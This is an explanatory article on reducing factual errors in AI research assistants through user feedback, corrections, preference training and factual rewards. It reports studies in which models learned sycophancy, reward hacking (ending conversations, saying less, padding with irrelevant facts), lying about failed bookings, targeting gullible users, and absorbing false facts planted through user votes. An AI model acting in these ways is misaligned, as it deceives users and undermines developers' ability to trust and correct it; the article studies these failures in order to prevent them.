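Across 97 two-week shopping runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the training examples. The correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always came with a lower score. This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures, which then make up more of its training examples. The correlation was also weaker, at −0.61, without the runs that had a perfectly informed judge.

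The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs in which the judge relied on the shopper's reactions, seven included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and in that run the judge had never accepted anything for training.

A research assistant is unlikely to collapse so suddenly. These runs had at most six training examples on the first night, so one polite message could account for most of them. A developer would normally pool reports from many users. The shopping skill was also narrow, since most of what the model learned, and later lost, was how to complete a purchase at all.

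Kongsilp then changed the judge so that it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. "Thank you for trying" doesn't count as one. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the judge mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The share of plain acceptances that it counted as success also fell, from 70% to 59%. This test probably overstates the new judge's accuracy, because Kongsilp designed the simulated shopper and built the new judge after seeing the old one fail with it.

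With the new judge, four of five runs stayed close to the best results for two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after training on a single example of politely giving up. By day 60, the other four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their training examples were failures. These runs received only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the decline.

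### When users can't see the failure

In the customer-service runs, reading the reactions better couldn't have solved the problem, because customers saw the conversation but not the database where the assistant was supposed to change their booking or order. Many sincerely thanked the assistant for work it hadn't done. As a result, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures.

Over 30 days, the larger model's completion rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. When the model trained only on real successes, the rate still fell to 13%. Those successes came mostly from airline tasks, and the model became worse at the other tasks. Each method was run only three times, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

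Most people who thank a research assistant are in the customers' position. Someone who hasn't opened the stroke paper will be as grateful for "halved" as for the correct 43%. Developers should treat thanks as evidence that an answer is accurate only if the user was able to check it, for example if the user quotes the paper or is one of its authors. A checker should still compare the answer with the paper before adding it to the training data. This is easier for a research assistant than for many other products, because the paper is usually available.

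### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no test of the ratings alone, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

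User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. OpenAI later promised to let problems such as hallucination and deception block releases even when users liked the model. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block them.

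In its first statement about GPT‑4o's flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This may help with flattery, which people can grow tired of. It is less likely to help with a wrong number in a summary, because a user who never discovers the error can stay satisfied for years.

A research assistant trained on ratings could learn to agree with its users about facts. Someone who believes that the drug halves the risk of stroke may give a thumbs-down to an answer that gives the figure as 43%. If enough users do this, the assistant will earn more reward by confirming what the question seems to assume, which is the opposite of what trap questions are meant to teach.

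### Training on "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what models can learn from user approval, because the researchers varied how much it counted. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart, called a "Love" reaction, to any message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used its score, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

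Each version was tested on real users with at least a million prompts. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a larger weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

Some of the extra hearts came from reward hacking. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still writing.

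The reward model was very good at predicting approval. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users tended to put hearts on factual answers that seemed correct to them, but this evidently wasn't enough to teach the reward model the difference. A developer who tested only how well it predicted user reactions would have missed this weakness.

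The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give them a heart reaction. In a research assistant, this penalty could discourage correct abstentions, as can user complaints that nobody has checked.

Han and colleagues suggest that the goodbyes might be remedied by rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. A research assistant's developer could similarly count approval only for answers whose claims have passed a check against their sources. Users' preferences about length or layout would still influence the training, but a pleasant tone couldn't make up for a false claim.

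### Hidden failures and random audits

A model can also earn approval by hiding errors. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked for a booking, but the tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

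The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Checking data before training can therefore fail if the checker detects only the most obvious form of a problem. Similarly, a research assistant whose searches are hidden from users could claim to have read a whole paper after opening only the abstract. A checker that only compares the answer with the paper would miss this, so it would also need a record of what the assistant opened.

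In another task, simulated users talked about personal problems, and only 2% of them rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The simulated users were deliberately easy to tell apart, with the susceptible ones described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with real people. A research assistant with a comparable problem would give careful answers to specialists and confident, oversimplified ones to people who seem unlikely to check.

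User ratings would not reveal such behaviour, because the affected users are satisfied. Developers can look for it by checking a random sample of real conversations, whatever their ratings. If the problem affects 2% of conversations, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one case. A sample of 300 will almost certainly contain one.

The auditor, whether a person or a model, still has to recognise the problem. Williams and colleagues found that language models could usually identify open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler steering. An auditor checking a research assistant should have the cited papers, the search record and enough time to read both.

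### Mistaken and malicious reports

Some users report errors that aren't there. Checking each report against the source will catch most of these false reports, but counting complaints can be misleading. If 50 people object to the same sentence, they may all share a misconception, such as the belief that camels store water in their humps. Training on the majority view would then teach the assistant that misconception.

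A user can also mislead the developer on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user with no special access can insert false facts into a model that learns from user votes. They inserted fake financial news and facts about invented things. A few hundred interactions could be enough, even when the training data also included honest feedback. The attack worked with DPO and another training method, and it didn't noticeably lower the models' general test scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss it.

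The models had only 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments on invented things, malicious examples made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples, far more than one person would normally contribute to a popular service. However, Hillel and colleagues cite earlier research on other kinds of training data in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. If this is also true of user votes, a lot of honest feedback won't provide much protection.

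One defence is to limit how many examples from any one account can enter a training run. With a limit of five, an attacker who needed 200 examples would have to control 40 accounts. This would probably make attacks harder but not impossible, since people can open more accounts. It would also exclude useful reports from an expert who had found 50 real errors in her field. Developers could avoid this by exempting reports that a checker has confirmed.

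Approvals need checking as much as complaints do, because a vote in favour of a false answer can train the model to repeat it. A checker can compare a claim about a published paper with the journal's own copy. Claims from the open web are harder to protect, because an attacker can publish a page containing the false claim. An answer that cites the page would match its source, so a checker that only compared the two would approve it.

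## Training on corrections, preferences and factual rewards

Suppose a checker has confirmed a user's report of an error about the stroke trial. The assistant wrote that 21 of the 100 treated patients had a stroke, but 21 is the paper's figure for the controls. The developer now has the question, the paper, the wrong answer and a corrected answer that only changes 21 to 12. The developer can use the corrected answer as an example to imitate, pair it with the wrong answer as a preference, train on the user's own words, or use the question for reinforcement learning. The model learns something slightly different in each case.

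### Imitating the corrected answer

In supervised finetuning, the model gets a prompt *x*, and training raises the probability of the corrected answer *y*. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is:

> L = −[log π(y₁) + log π(y₂) + … + log π(yₙ)]

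A token the model already gives a 99% probability adds 0.01 to the loss. If the model gives "12" only a 10% probability, that token adds 2.3, so it will probably account for most of what the model learns from the example.

What the model learns depends on whether the prompt includes the paper. If it does, the model can reduce the loss by finding the count for the treated group there, a skill that carries over to other trials. If the prompt contains only the question, the model has to memorise the number. This trains it to state a figure it had no way of knowing, and it may do the same when someone asks about another trial.

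Two papers from 2024 support this worry. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues finetuned a model on trivia questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts more slowly than facts consistent with its earlier training, and as it learned the new facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. The model made up confident answers if those examples contained confident answers, but tended to write "I don't know" if they contained that instead.

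The results of a single trial are likely to be unfamiliar to a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model should be expected to make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if its original training data contain no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in those data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any finetuning. The number of strokes in a small trial is a similar kind of fact, because it follows no pattern and is likely to appear rarely in the data.

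Developers can avoid teaching new facts by having the model write several answers and finetuning it on the most accurate one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered from memory after some written reasoning. The share of its claims that a web search supported rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried much the same method with Qwen3-8B, and the share of false claims in long answers barely fell, from 61.9% to 60.9%. Finetuning a model on its own best answers seems safe but weak. A minimal correction to the model's answer, with the source paper in the prompt, at least adds the information that the model got wrong.

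### Preference pairs

The same error also gives a preference pair, with the corrected answer *y⁺* and the original answer *y⁻*. A reward model gives each answer a score *r(x, y)*, and its loss for one pair is:

> L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the corrected answer is better. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the corrected answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

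DPO, which needs no reward model, uses the probabilities of whole answers instead of scores:

> L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy from before training, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer *y* after prompt *x*. Each fraction shows how much more likely an answer has become since training began. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

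The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If two answers begin with "Of the treated patients," and one continues with 12 and the other with 21, the shared opening words cancel out in the comparison, and nearly all of the training signal comes from the number. If the two answers share only a topic, every word contributes, and the number is a tiny part of the difference.

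If the developer took the better answer from later in the conversation and it began "You're right, I apologise for the confusion," the model would learn to apologise to people who haven't complained. Length causes a similar problem. If the better answer is usually longer, a reward model can reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher, without checking any numbers against a paper. In factual training the bias is often towards shorter answers, because removing false statements shortens an answer.

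Training on minimal pairs can make the correct answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Doubling the probability of the correct answer and halving that of the wrong one gives the same loss as halving the probability of the correct answer and cutting that of the wrong one to an eighth. In the second case, the model becomes less likely to write either answer and more likely to write something else. A developer can guard against this by also finetuning on the corrected answer.

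Training on preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy began with FactTune, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a model write several answers to each question, ranked the answers by the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO, all without human labels. Compared with the chat version of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. Another version ranked the answers by the model's own confidence instead of by Wikipedia support.

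To guard against the length problem, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues paired the two of ten answers to each question that differed most in accuracy, provided that the difference was more than 10 percentage points and the lengths were within about 10% of each other. After finetuning and DPO, the share of the model's claims that had support rose from 45% to 68%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. However, GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the new answers over the original model's only 38% of the time. The paired answers evidently still differed in more than accuracy, despite their similar lengths. Chen, Asai and colleagues used the same precaution and saw a smaller gain in accuracy, with false claims falling from 62% to 53%, but almost no loss in general quality.

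### Learning directly from the user's reply

A developer can also train on a user's reply, such as "that is the control group", without writing a correction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that is given extra information, in this case the user's next message.

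The method first records the probability that the model gave to each token of its original answer. It then adds the user's reply *o* to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as guidance, and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. The training signal for the *i*-th token is the difference between the logarithms:

> Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

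Suppose the model gave "21" a probability of 60% at first and 6% once it had the user's reply. The signal for that token is log(0.06/0.60), or −2.3, so training makes the token less likely. The words "of the treated patients" would have about the same probability both times, so their signal would be near zero and training would barely change them. Unlike a thumbs-down rating, this method could identify the error without anyone having to work out which of 30 claims the user meant. In the version used for the experiments, though, training changes only the probabilities of tokens in the original answer, so it makes "21" less likely without specifically making "12" more likely.

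The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, in which users had often expressed dissatisfaction. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following exact instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Ordinary finetuning on the answers in the same conversations, written by older OpenAI models, halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, so the gains didn't come from imitating those answers.

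None of this shows that the method reduces factual errors. In the closest tests, Qwen3-8B rose from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and stayed at about 36.5% on TruthfulQA. No experiment measured hallucination or faithfulness to a source. Most of the paper's examples concern tone, format or length, where the user is the best judge of what the answer should have been.

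Users can be wrong about facts, and the method doesn't check their claims. If a user wrongly insists that the 12 strokes occurred among the controls and the model gives in, the correct number gets a negative signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell honest replies from manipulative ones. For a research assistant, a checker should confirm the complaint before the model trains on it. Keeping the paper in the prompt would also help, since the model could compare the complaint with the source before its probabilities change, though the experiments didn't test this.

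### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the developer keeps the question and the paper, lets the assistant write new answers and rewards each one. The reward has to settle what an uncertain assistant should do. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k*. If the assistant's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for giving it is:

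> p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

This is greater than 0, the reward for abstaining, when:

> p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that might be right has a positive expected reward. With a penalty of *k* = 1, the assistant must be more than 50% sure for a guess to have a positive expected reward, with *k* = 3 more than 75%, and with *k* = 9 more than 90%. If the assistant has lost track of the table's columns and is only 60% sure that 21 belongs to the treated group, answering with *k* = 3 has an expected reward of −0.6, so it would do better to abstain or reread the table.

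Training makes the assistant abstain more often on the kinds of question it usually guesses wrong, because guessing on them gets a lower average reward than abstaining. The assistant doesn't have to calculate this itself. The training works only to the extent that the assistant can tell these questions from the ones it usually gets right.

Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, they set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same rule rearranged. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.) Their main argument is that models keep hallucinating because most popular tests don't penalize wrong answers. Nine of the ten they reviewed gave abstentions no credit, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when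 uncertain. Searching doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing.

They also propose stating the threshold in the question. A model trained with one hidden penalty can learn only one level of caution, but one trained with several stated penalties could learn to be more careful when a user asks. That would suit a research assistant, because someone checking a drug dose can tolerate fewer errors than someone exploring a new topic.

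The same calculation shows what other rewards encourage. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, guessing gets a higher average reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 2.7% of questions correctly and 70.6% wrongly on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, so most of its guesses fell below that threshold. After training, it got 1.8% right and 13.0% wrong. On easier trivia, wrong answers fell from 66% to 29% while right answers rose from 34% to 45%. Another model in the study learned to hold back before it learned to answer better, with wrong answers falling quickly at the start of training and accuracy rising only after that.

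### Scoring well by saying less

A research report contains many claims, so it can't be scored simply as right, wrong or absent, and the reward has to combine the results for each claim. The strictest rule gives 1 if every claim is correct and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims gets the reward 77% of the time, one with ten claims 60% and one with 20 claims 36%. A model can therefore more than double its average reward by cutting a 20-claim answer to five claims, without learning anything about the subject.

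Wang and colleagues (2025) used this rule for long answers and subtracted up to 0.2 if an answer gave too little information. By the same arithmetic, that deduction is too small, because a sparse five-claim answer would still earn 0.57 on average, compared with 0.36 for a detailed 20-claim answer. Their models did become brief. When Qwen3-4B answered from a supplied document, the share of its answers with no unsupported claim rose from 47% to 79%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. They also tried rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

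Chen, Asai and colleagues also use an all-or-nothing reward. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, as much as a right answer. On this reward alone, guessing would never beat abstaining, whatever the model's confidence. What keeps the model answering is the second term in the quantity that training maximises:

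> expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. Giving up a correct answer that the frozen copy was likely to write increases the divergence without raising the reward. Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" also increases the divergence, but it raises the reward from 0 to 1.

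In tests where Qwen3-8B answered from memory, this training cut the share of false claims in its long answers from 62% to 38%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions, often about obscure subjects, the model abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

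In a run with a weaker KL penalty, the model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. The researchers also stopped training whenever the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the final models kept their other skills.

The reward also leaves a gap for research assistants, because it penalizes contradictions but not unsupported claims. An assistant would lose the reward for putting the 21 strokes in the treated group, provided the checker had the right passage, but would keep it if it invented a result for women, which the paper does not report.

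Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give partial credit instead. Their reward for an answer in the right format is:

> R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number with support from a web search. *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

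| Reward terms | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

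GPT-4o rated the version with the most accurate and most detailed answers lowest. That version had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model with almost no information about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The main model therefore leaves out the detail term (λ = 0).

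The reward for accuracy alone didn't shorten the answers here, which is a little surprising. The "+ 1" in the first term may be part of the reason. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer with a single correct claim earns only 0.5, while an answer with 50 correct claims earns 0.98.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested a reward based on the share of supported claims. It reduced false claims in long answers to 41%, almost as far as their all-or-nothing reward did, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 55 to 42, compared with 54 under the all-or-nothing reward. The comparison apparently left out the quality term that fixed the problem in the table above, so partial credit might still work with that term included. Both studies relied on automatic checks throughout and had the models answer from memory.

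### Rewarding what the answer should contain

Counting claims gives a fact about immigration law the same weight as the main result of a trial. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each question its own rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. For the stroke trial, the required points might be the count in each group, the relative reduction and the size of the trial, and the length of follow-up might be optional.

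Two language models draft the rubric and a third merges the drafts. Covering all the required points earns a coverage score *C* of 0.8, with proportionally less for covering some of them. Optional points can add the remaining 0.2, but only once the required list is complete. The full reward is:

> R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

*G* is 1 if every sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise, and *W* is again a preference over the original model's answer. Without *W*, a fully supported answer scores 0.58 if it covers one of four required points and 0.82 if it covers all four. An answer that covers all four but contains an unsupported sentence scores 0.32.

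The researchers tested several rewards on four sets of questions. The set closest to a research assistant's work asks for answers based on a supplied document. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over two language models that acted as judges:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Support only (*G*) | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
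| Combined | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Rubric only (*C*) | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

The support-only version improved its score by cutting half its claims, and the answers lost information that users needed. In early runs with a second model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, answers shrank so fast under the support-only reward that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The combined reward was clearly better for that model. Coverage was 70%, compared with 42% with support only, and 77% of answers had no unsupported sentence, about the same as with support only.

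For Qwen, the combined reward lost much of the improvement in support. One possible reason is that *G* drops to 0 at the first unsupported sentence, so further ones carry no extra penalty. On a hard question where the model is likely to make at least one unsupported claim, its best strategy is to cover as many points as it can. A reward that penalised each unsupported claim would avoid this. The test also favours the rubric rewards somewhat, since the researchers built the training and test rubrics in the same way.

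The averages over all four sets are less informative. Qwen's average coverage fell from 46% to 33% with the support-only reward, mostly because of biographies written from memory, where coverage fell sharply under every reward.

A checklist can also come from the model's own knowledge. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples eight answers to each question from the model before training, checks their claims against Wikipedia and keeps the confirmed ones. During training, the model is rewarded for including these facts and penalized for contradicting them. Because the model could already state every fact on the list, this avoids teaching it to say things it doesn't know. According to the paper, when rewards were based on accuracy alone, answers consistently lost relevant facts, while the checklist gave a better balance of accuracy and completeness.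 A list of what the model remembers is less useful for a research assistant, but developers could take the checklist from the paper the assistant is citing.

A complete checklist is hard to write in advance for long reports that draw on many sources. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues dealt with this by updating the rubric while they trained an open 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations. A language model compared the latest reports on the same question and added new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that a search had just found, and others penalised tricks the model had begun to use. The system kept the criteria that best separated good reports from bad ones. *RLAC* similarly keeps training its critic along with the model it criticises. DR Tulu did much better than earlier open systems on four tests of long research answers and matched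 or beat some commercial ones. Those tests grade the overall quality of a report, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer factual errors.

### False facts on the way to a right answer

Most current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. Suppose the assistant's reasoning first wrongly puts the 21 strokes in the treated group, then corrects this, and the final answer gives the right number. The answer earns the full reward, and training makes the whole text more likely, including the false sentence.

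Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether rewarding a correct answer also reinforces false statements in the reasoning that led to it. They trained six open models with reinforcement learning on trivia questions and on questions about stories. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made each one an option in a four-choice question. They then measured how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that had rewarded that reasoning.

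On average, the models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from comparable questions that weren't used in training. It made almost no difference whether the reasoning had later retracted the statement. When "None of the above" replaced one of the other wrong options, the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it. Roughly 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements.

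The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, and the training method suggests why. GRPO, the method in this study and most of the others above, has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A right answer has an advantage of about 0.4 when seven of eight answers are right, but about 2.6 when it is the only right one. Training then reinforces everything in that answer much more strongly, including any false statements.

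The researchers point out that choosing a false statement from a list isn't the same as writing it in an answer. They found that the models also became more likely to produce the false statements in response to the original questions. But they didn't measure whether the final answers contained more errors, and the models had no sources to consult. The result is best read as a side effect that can reduce the gains from factual rewards, not as a reason to give them up.

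There is no easy fix yet. A KL penalty reduced the effect by only about half a percentage point. Checking every statement in the reasoning is resource-intensive and can make answers worse. Wang and colleagues (2025) got better answers from supplied documents this way but worse answers from memory, perhaps because the checker treated tentative steps as final claims. Scoring a short summary of the reasoning gave more balanced results. A research assistant may be less likely to try out false facts if the relevant passage is already in its prompt, but neither study tested that explanation.

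### Mixing adversarial, reported and ordinary data

Ordinary questions can balance the biases of adversarial questions, trap questions and user reports, but most of them contain no error to learn from.

In GRPO, a question provides no learning signal if all eight answers to it earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. A training set with 80% ordinary questions may therefore get far less than 80% of its effect from them. They are still worth including as a safeguard against unnecessary refusals. If the model starts refusing questions that it used to answer, some answers in the group will earn less than others, and training will discourage the refusals, provided that a refusal earns a lower reward than a right answer.

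The clearest evidence on proportions is for trap questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports that most models learned to abstain when 10% of the training questions were trap questions, but that accuracy fell a lot at 50%. Wang and colleagues (2025) made 25% of their mathematics problems unanswerable. One of their models improved at competition mathematics and the other stayed level or got slightly worse, but they used only one mix, so the share of trap questions may not be the reason for these results.

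They also found that prompt wording matters. In one run, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to write "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out the instruction, the model never abstained on unanswerable questions. Developers should vary how trap questions are phrased and put a standing instruction about abstention in the assistant's system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation.

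The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues supports keeping adversarial questions that the model answered correctly as well as those that fooled it. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared training on user conversations selected for signs of feedback with training on the same number of random ones. The selected conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points, and the random ones raised it by 1.4. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the selected conversations raised the score by 1.5 points, while the random ones lowered it by only 0.6.

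None of these experiments varied the shares of adversarial questions, confirmed reports and ordinary questions together, so they can't show which mix works best. A cautious developer might start with mostly ordinary questions and about 10% adversarial ones, then change one share at a time.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how much of the training data each kind of error should make up. In the earlier example, a training set in proportion to the reports would have four dead links for every overstated finding, even though overstatements were nine times as common as dead links. The five confirmed reports of overstatements are too few to match that ratio in the training data, but question writers can use them as models for similar cases from other papers, and a program can make more by deleting caveats from correct answers.

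## Measuring whether factual errors have fallen

A developer who trains the assistant on the corrected stroke answer and then asks the same question again will learn very little. If the assistant now answers 12, it may have learned to check which column of a table a number belongs to, memorised the number, or learned a shortcut, such as assigning the smaller count to the treated group. That shortcut fails for any trial in which the drug did harm.

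The test therefore has to use questions that the developer kept out of training. It is best to choose them before training starts, so that nobody can later pick the ones that make the result look good.

### Four test sets

Developers can use confirmed user reports held out of training to test whether the assistant still makes the kinds of mistakes that users notice. Splitting the reports at random can leak test answers into training. If one user reports the swapped stroke counts and another reports a wrong relative reduction from the same paper, training on one report can teach the assistant the answer to the other. To prevent this, developers can keep all reports about a paper on the same side of the split, or train on reports received up to a certain date and test on later ones about other papers.

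New adversarial questions show what the assistant still gets wrong when someone is trying to make it fail. They should come from people or models that did not help write the training questions, since the assistant may have learned one writer's habits. OpenAI took this precaution with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. In the tests reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of the training data.

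Neither set shows how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. Measuring that requires a random sample of real use, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to get one before release. OpenAI sampled past text-only ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let it use their data to improve models. It then had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last answer in each conversation, and labelled the results automatically.

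To check the method, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last answers and compared the rewrites with the originals. For a group of behaviours that includes concealing uncertainty and fabricating facts, the simulated rate was typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI therefore compared GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's, which removes some of the error they share. By this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresented finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI's comments suggest that fabricated facts became somewhat more common, though it calls their overall rate very low and says the model that judges them is less precise.

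The fourth set consists of questions from fields absent from training. If the training cases came from medicine and economics, the test might use geology. This set can reveal the problem that Kaushik and colleagues found, in which training on questions that had fooled a model made it worse on most outside datasets. Leaving out a few papers from each training field wouldn't reveal it, because the assistant would still have been trained on similar papers.

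A random sample has to be large, because most of its answers contain no error. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and training reduces this to 4%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a developer needs about 6,700 checked answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. On a set of hard questions where the old model is wrong 53% of the time, the same relative improvement can be detected with about 350 answers from each model. Having both models answer the same questions usually reduces these numbers. Hard questions therefore let a developer detect a change with fewer checked answers, but the random sample is still needed to estimate how much the change matters to users.

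### OpenAI's results on flagged conversations

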